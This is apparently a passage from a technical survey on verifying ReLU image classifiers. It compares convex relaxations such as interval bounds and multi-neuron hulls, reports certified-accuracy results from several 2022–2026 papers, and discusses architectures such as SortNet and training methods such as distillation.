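| 20 | 1 | 20 | 524,288 |

The exponential gap thus requires a verifier that splits in an unlucky order or continues until every neuron is stable. The inequality with $\mathcal{A}$ relies on the second condition. A single ReLU on $[-1, 1]$ has two activation patterns, but the triangle relaxation bounds it exactly without a split, so $\mathcal{A}$ is not a lower limit for a verifier that stops as soon as its bounds are exact.

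Suppose both verifiers may choose their pieces freely and stop once their bounds are exact. If the multi-neuron relaxation is at least as tight as the triangle, its verifier still never needs more pieces, because any set of pieces that works for the triangle also works for $\mathcal{P}_1$. It doesn't always need fewer, since an affine network takes one piece with either relaxation. On their poster, Mao and colleagues say that the worst-case number is "strictly smaller" with multi-neuron relaxations for every certification problem, but the theorem proves only a weak inequality, and the affine network shows that it can't be strict in general.

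Piece counts also don't measure how much computation each piece takes. For the running maximum, the number of constraints in $\mathcal{P}_1$ grows only linearly with $d$, so one piece takes little computation. But $\mathcal{P}_1$ needs just one piece for every network with a single hidden layer, and verifying those networks is already coNP-hard, so all the difficulty is in computing one hull. According to the poster, fewer subproblems don't by themselves mean a shorter running time.

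## What the theorems mean for building verifiable networks

Researchers usually measure a verifiable classifier by its certified accuracy, the share of test images that it classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no perturbation up to a given radius changes the class. On CIFAR-10, ordinary networks classify more than 95% of test images correctly. The best ReLU networks trained for verification reach about 65% certified accuracy when each colour value may change by up to 2 out of 255, and about 36% when it may change by up to 8.

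### Where the accuracy goes

In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained pairs of networks with the same seven-layer architecture. They used only adversarial training for one network in each pair, which means training on perturbed images found by an attack, without any relaxation. They trained the other with interval bounds as well. In the table, attack accuracy is the share of images that a network still classifies correctly under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. No verifier can certify more than that share for the same network. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

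| Data set and radius | Adversarial training: clean / attack | With interval bounds: clean / attack / certified |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.4 / 93.8 | 98.9 / 94.6 / 94.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.7 / 72.4 | 79.2 / 68.4 / 65.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.6 / 42.0 | 53.7 / 36.7 / 35.8 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.8 / 33.2 | 40.1 / 31.1 / 28.2 |

On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, certified accuracy is about 59 percentage points below ordinary accuracy. The adversarially trained network already loses 53 of those points, although its training used no relaxation. Failed proofs account for less than one point, the difference between 36.7% and 35.8%. For this architecture, verifiability mainly reduces accuracy on unperturbed images, from 73.6% to 53.7%.

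However, adversarial training alone doesn't give verifiable networks. For the adversarially trained networks in the table, the verifier could not certify any of the first ten test images within 1,000 seconds per image.

The published figures are somewhat optimistic. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) point out in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that researchers in this field commonly tune their training settings on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate images, the results on CIFAR-10 were worse in almost every comparison.

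### Intervals favour weights with matching signs

Baader and colleagues think their theorems may explain the gap. All the leading training methods they discuss use IBP, which can't bound even $|x|$ exactly, and no single-neuron relaxation is exact for the maximum. If training rewards tight bounds, it may steer networks away from functions that need such operations. They expect tighter relaxations to make more networks usable, if someone can solve the optimisation problems.

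A network with two linear layers and no ReLUs shows how intervals could restrict the weights. Let the layers be $W_1$ and $W_2$, and let every input vary by $\varepsilon$ in either direction. The true half-width of output $i$ and the one that IBP computes are

$$\varepsilon \sum_j \Big|\sum_k (W_2)_{ik}(W_1)_{kj}\Big| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \varepsilon \sum_j \sum_k \big|(W_2)_{ik}(W_1)_{kj}\big|.$$

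They are equal only if all paths with nonzero weight from any one input to any one output have the same sign. If no weight is zero, this holds only for networks whose weights all become positive after flipping the signs of some inputs, hidden neurons and outputs. With 100 neurons in each of the three layers, the network has 20,000 weights, and only 299 of their signs can be chosen freely.

Random weights fall far short of this. For independent normally distributed weights and $d$ hidden neurons, the true width is about $\sqrt{\pi/(2d)}$ of the interval width, or about one eighth for $d = 100$. A 2024 paper on interval training by Mao, Müller, Fischer and Vechev calls this ratio propagation tightness. According to Melis and colleagues, the paper shows that interval training raises the ratio, that training without IBP does not, and that too much pressure to raise it worsens the trade-off between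 clean and certified accuracy.

The sign condition also applies to a ReLU network on any box where all its neurons are stable, counting only paths through active neurons. The restriction is local because different neurons can be active for different images. Where the condition holds, brightening a pixel changes a given class score in the same direction along every such path. That seems a poor fit for photographs, where the meaning of a bright pixel depends on its surroundings.

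But a classifier doesn't need exact bounds. The approximation theorem provides ReLU networks with interval bounds as close to exact as one likes, and a small error is harmless if the correct class leads by enough. The verifier can also split the problem when its first bounds are too loose. Methods that mix attacks with intervals rely on this. One of them, MTL-IBP, minimises

$$\alpha \cdot (\text{loss computed from interval bounds}) + (1 - \alpha) \cdot (\text{loss on the attacked image}).$$

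Kaulen and colleagues list results for a published MTL-IBP network on CIFAR-10. At radius 2/255, linear bounds alone certify 51.4% of the test images, and splitting raises this to 63.2%. We can therefore infer little about this network from limits on what a single relaxation can bound exactly. At 8/255, the figures are 34.6% and 35.4%, so nearly every certificate comes from the linear bounds alone, and their looseness could matter more.

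The best weight for the interval loss, $\alpha$, is small. Melis and colleagues varied $\alpha$ between 0.05 and 0.0005 for their own method on TinyImageNet. As $\alpha$ fell, clean and attack accuracy rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then collapsed.

### Better tuning closes part of the gap

A convex relaxation limits which functions a network can represent with exact bounds, and these limits are the same for every learning rate and training schedule. If tuning alone greatly improves the results, the earlier networks had therefore not reached any limit of expressivity.

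CTBench, a library and benchmark that Mao, Balauca and Vechev published in 2025, reimplemented the main training methods in one code base and tuned each by grid search. Plain IBP training reached 56.0% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, up from 52.9% in an earlier publication. The best method in CTBench, MTL-IBP, reached 64.4%.

Kaulen and colleagues went further, running 300 trials for each method and benchmark to find settings that gave good combinations of clean and certified accuracy instead of a single best number. They kept the same architecture and relaxations. The table compares some of their networks with those from CTBench. SABR computes interval bounds only over a small box around an attacked image. CROWN-IBP uses intervals inside the network but the tighter linear bounds for its output.

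| Method and benchmark | CTBench: clean / certified | Retuned: clean / certified |
|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP, CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.6 / 57.1 | 76.3 / 60.9 |
| SABR, TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 30.6 / 21.0 | 40.6 / 28.9 |
| MTL-IBP, TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 36.0 / 27.7 | 39.8 / 30.7 |
| IBP, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.5 / 35.3 | 51.0 / 35.4 |
| MTL-IBP, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.3 / 35.4 | 54.2 / 35.3 |

The retuned MTL-IBP network reaches 30.7% on TinyImageNet, which also beats the 28.2% that Melis and colleagues report as the state of the art. On MNIST at radius 0.3, retuned plain IBP training reaches 94.0%, the same as their newer method. At the smaller radii, much of the apparent progress between methods came from better tuning.

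At radius 8/255, tuning hardly changed certified accuracy. Old and new ReLU methods all reach about 35%, which looks like a ceiling. SortNet, which uses sorting units instead of ReLUs, certifies 40.4% at the same radius, so the images themselves allow higher accuracy. Because of such results, De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limitations here.

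ReLU networks with a certified accuracy of at least 40.4% exist, even with IBP as the only verifier. SortNet computes a continuous function, so by the approximation theorem some ReLU network makes the same predictions on all the boxes that SortNet certifies, with interval bounds tight enough to prove them. The known construction would make such networks extremely large, so the ceiling on certified accuracy may still hold for ReLU networks of practical size.

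Overlap between classes could cap certified accuracy at some higher level. If two images from different classes differ by at most 16/255 in every colour value, some perturbed image is within 8/255 of both, so no classifier can be certified on both originals. This overlap can't explain why ReLU networks reach only 35% while SortNet reaches 40%. A shortage of training data may limit both kinds of network, and De Palma notes that extra generated images have helped networks related to SortNet.

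### Why looser bounds trained better

For years IBP, the loosest relaxation, gave the best training results, which is odd if expressivity determines how well training works. Baader and colleagues credit Jovanović and colleagues (2022) with the explanation that training needs a loss that is continuous in the weights and not too sensitive to small changes in them. Of the relaxations Jovanović and colleagues compared, only IBP met both conditions.

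A tighter relaxation can make a bound discontinuous, even for a single neuron. Let the neuron compute $\rho(x + b)$ for $x \in [-1, 1]$. DeepPoly normally chooses whichever of its two lower lines encloses the smaller area with the chord. For $b < 0$ it chooses the line of slope 0, which gives the lower bound 0. For $b$ slightly above 0 it chooses the line of slope 1, which gives the lower bound $b - 1$, close to $-1$. An arbitrarily small change in $b$ can therefore make the bound jump by 1. The gradient does not reveal this jump, since it is 0 on one side and 1 on the other. IBP gives the lower bound 0 on both sides.

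One remedy is to average the loss over random changes of the weights. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, replace the loss $L(\theta)$ by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[L(\theta + \delta)\big],$$

where $\delta$ is normally distributed noise. In the example, noise with standard deviation 0.1 turns the jump into a slope. At $b = 0$, the averaged bound falls by about 3.5 per unit of $b$.

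They use two algorithms, PGPE and RGS. PGPE compares the losses at randomly changed weights, so it works even for relaxations without usable gradients. RGS uses gradients and needs much less computation. (Averaging the gradients on the two sides of the jump gives $+\tfrac12$, which has the wrong sign, so if RGS helps, it is presumably by smoothing out other kinds of roughness.) With tight relaxations, these algorithms beat the best existing methods on the same architecture in many settings, so at least part of the old disadvantage of tight relaxations came from the optimisation. However, interval-based training and SortNet still lead the 2026 comparisons.

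The retuned CROWN-IBP results also show that looser bounds don't always train better; it depends on the radius and the schedule. CROWN-IBP can shift gradually from linear output bounds to pure intervals during training, a schedule that later work had dropped. Kaulen and colleagues found that keeping more of the linear bounds until the end worked best on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, with 60.9% certified accuracy against 56.0% for retuned IBP. At 8/255, the final weight of the linear bounds had to be close to zero.

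### Learning from a robust network

Adversarially trained networks are accurate but hard to verify, and they can serve as teachers for networks that are easier to verify. In De Palma's method, CC-Dist, the teacher and student have the same architecture. The student minimises a loss that combines adversarial attacks with interval bounds, plus a term that pulls its last hidden layer towards the teacher's values for the unperturbed image. That term uses the same mixture of attacked values and interval bounds. The table shows averages over six training runs, with 95% confidence intervals for certified accuracy.

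| Data set and radius | Clean accuracy: without / with teacher | Certified accuracy: without / with teacher |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.8 / 81.6 | 63.5 ± 0.3 / 64.4 ± 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.1 / 55.2 | 34.9 ± 0.4 / 35.1 ± 0.5 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.3 / 43.9 | 26.5 ± 0.2 / 27.6 ± 0.2 |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | 26.4 / 28.6 | 13.6 ± 0.2 / 14.1 ± 0.2 |

The gains are modest, but they came without changing the student's architecture or relaxation, so the earlier training had missed better networks that were already available. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the teacher could be certified on only 1.2% of the first 500 test images, and the student on 64.4%. At 8/255, the teacher improved clean accuracy but made no clear difference to certified accuracy.

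Melis and colleagues train the student to match the teacher's class probabilities instead of its hidden layer. The student receives the attacked image and the teacher receives the original. The researchers add the interval loss separately. Matching probabilities gives the student's scores a finite target. If the teacher gives two classes probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, the student's scores for them should differ by $\log 8 \approx 2.1$. Ordinary labels set no such target, because the loss keeps falling as the correct class's score rises further above the others. In the researchers' own runs, the new method beat CC-Dist by 5.4 points of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. But CC-Dist reached only 59.8% in those runs, compared with De Palma's average of 64.4%. The new method's lead over De Palma's figure is less than one point.

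### Which designs have guarantees

Networks with non-negative weights, which IBP bounds exactly on every box, can be useful for the part of a model that should depend monotonically on its inputs. But they can't closely approximate the maximum of two inputs.

Additive models are a less restrictive choice. Let

$$f(x) = f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_d(x_d),$$

where each $f_i$ is any piecewise-linear function of one input. Each $f_i$ has a network that the triangle relaxation bounds exactly on every interval. In a box the inputs vary independently, so the exact bounds of the terms add up to the exact bounds of $f$. A model with two classes can use the sign of $f$ as its decision. The drawback is that no input can change the effect of another, which suits some tables of measurements but not images.

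Networks with one hidden layer have exact but generally intractable $\mathcal{P}_1$ bounds, and stacking several such blocks loses the guarantee of exactness. Experiments don't show an advantage for shallow networks either. Kaulen and colleagues compared networks with five, seven and nine layers on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. A wide seven-layer network gave very strong results for all the methods, while five-layer networks were only occasionally among the best. Greater width didn't always help, since standard seven-layer networks made up more than half of the best ones for SABR. These were preliminary runs with a time limit of 300 seconds per image, which may have favoured smaller networks.

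Clipping the output makes the bounds exact on one region if the designer knows the true minimum and maximum there. This is of limited use for classification. Suppose $f$ is the difference between two class scores, and IBP bounds it by $[L, U]$. Clipping $f$ to $[m, n]$ with $m < 0 < n$ changes the lower bound to $\max(m, L)$ if $L \le n$. This is positive only if $L$ was already positive, so the clip does not help verify the classification. Setting $m$ above zero would make the lower bound positive, but only because the designer assumed that $f$ is positive. Clips inside a network are more useful, and the networks in the approximation theorem depend on them, but none of the training comparisons above tests an architecture built around such clips.

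### Units that take a maximum or sort

The impossibility theorem for the maximum is about ReLU networks. If the network may use a maximum as a basic unit, IBP bounds that unit exactly on every box:

$$\max\big([l_1, u_1], [l_2, u_2]\big) = \big[\max(l_1, l_2),\; \max(u_1, u_2)\big].$$

The absolute value also becomes easy when written as $|x| = \max(0, x, -x)$. On $[-1, \tfrac12]$, for example, IBP bounds $x$ by $[-1, \tfrac12]$ and $-x$ by $[-\tfrac12, 1]$. It therefore bounds the maximum by $[0, 1]$, which is the true range of $|x|$.

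With this unit, the construction that gave exact triangle bounds for every piecewise-linear function of one variable also works for IBP, because the absolute value was the only obstacle. Functions of several variables remain difficult. For example, IBP bounds $\max(x + y, x - y)$ by $[-2, 2]$ on $[-1, 1]^2$. The function equals $x + |y|$, so its true range is $[-1, 2]$.

SortNet, which Bohang Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2022, goes further in this direction. Each of its neurons adds a bias to every input, takes absolute values, sorts them by size and returns a weighted sum of the sorted list. If every input changes by at most $\varepsilon$, so do the absolute values and the entries of the sorted list. Because the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, the neuron's output also changes by at most $\varepsilon$. The same holds for the whole network, which is what "1-Lipschitz"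 means here.

Within radius $\varepsilon$, each class score changes by at most $\varepsilon$, so an image is certified if the correct class leads by more than $2\varepsilon$. Checking this takes only one ordinary evaluation of the network and no relaxation. The bound is not exact in general, since the scores may change by much less.

| Data set and radius | SortNet, certified | ReLU network of Melis and colleagues, certified |
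|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.1 | 98.5 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.4 | 94.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 56.9 | 65.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 40.4 | 35.8 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 18.2 | 28.2 |

SortNet does better only at the largest radius on CIFAR-10, 8/255, and is far behind on TinyImageNet, so replacing ReLUs with sorting units doesn't help in general. The comparison also changes the units, the training and the certification method together, so it doesn't show how much of the advantage at 8/255 comes from being able to sort. De Palma suggests trying distillation on networks like SortNet next.

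### Joint constraints on selected neurons

A verifier can also keep the network unchanged and use tighter bounds where they are most needed. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, 2026) describes a method that starts with bounds for single neurons, then selects a few neurons to bound jointly. It selects them with the rules verifiers use to decide which neuron to split, since those rules are meant to find neurons whose bounds are too loose. The verifier computes joint constraints for the selected neurons, tightens all the bounds and repeats. The paper proves that the result is never looser than the single-neuron bounds. In tests on fully connected MNIST networks, the verifier Marabou solved 49% more problems with this method than without it, in 17% less time.

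*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats whole layers jointly, for perturbations of limited Euclidean length. These perturbations form a ball, which coordinate-wise intervals enclose loosely. In $n$ dimensions, the corners of the smallest box around a ball are $\sqrt{n}$ times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, or about 55 times for a CIFAR-10 image. Instead of enclosing each layer's inputs in a new box, the method represents them as an affine image of the previous layer's outputs. To keep the computation manageable, it replaces a demanding matrix condition with a simpler one that still guarantees valid bounds. On five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks trained without limits on their Lipschitz constants, verified accuracy rose by 17% to 57.5% over earlier methods.

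How much such methods can improve certified accuracy depends on how the network was trained. For the ReLU network of Melis and colleagues on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, accuracy under attack exceeds certified accuracy by only 3.3 points, so even a perfect verifier could add at most 3.3 points to the certified accuracy. For its adversarially trained teacher, accuracy under attack is 72% and certified accuracy is close to zero. Tighter verification could therefore help far more on networks like the teacher, which are also more accurate.

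### Training with joint constraints

Nobody seems to have trained a network with a multi-neuron relaxation yet. Mao and colleagues note that existing certified training uses single-neuron relaxations, and they leave training with multi-neuron constraints to future work. Researchers have used these constraints only to verify networks that were already trained, as in MN-BaB, a verifier that several training papers used for their final results.

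Mao and colleagues expect that training with joint constraints may be more effective, because multi-neuron relaxations can bound more functions exactly. One reason for doubt is that IBP became the basis of the most successful training methods even though it can bound fewer functions exactly than any of the tighter relaxations. A multi-neuron relaxation would need a loss that training can minimize, and it would have to recompute the joint constraints after every weight update. Choosing only a few neurons, as Shmuel and Katz do, would reduce the computation, but the selection could change abruptly during training and make the loss jump, as DeepPoly's choice of slope does.

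The nearest existing work trains directly against a relaxation's looseness, though it still treats each ReLU separately. Tsay (2026), in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, studies networks that stand in for a complicated function inside an optimisation problem. An exact solver describes each unstable ReLU with input $z \in [l, u]$ and output $r$ by a variable $a$ that must be 0 or 1:

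$$r \ge 0, \qquad r \ge z, \qquad r \le z - l(1 - a), \qquad r \le ua.$$

If $a$ can take any value between 0 and 1, $r$ can be largest at $a = (z - l)/(u - l)$, where both upper limits equal the chord. The relaxed problem is therefore the triangle relaxation with the given bounds $l$ and $u$. Tsay adds the relaxation's error at the training points to the loss and gets the gradient from the dual variables, which the linear-programming solver returns anyway. Other terms in the loss penalise wide neuron bounds and unstable neurons.

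These penalties cut the exact solver's running time by a factor of up to 10,000, while the networks stayed about as accurate. The tasks were regression problems, including a function of two inputs learned by a network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. On networks of that size, joint constraints would also be practical to use during training.
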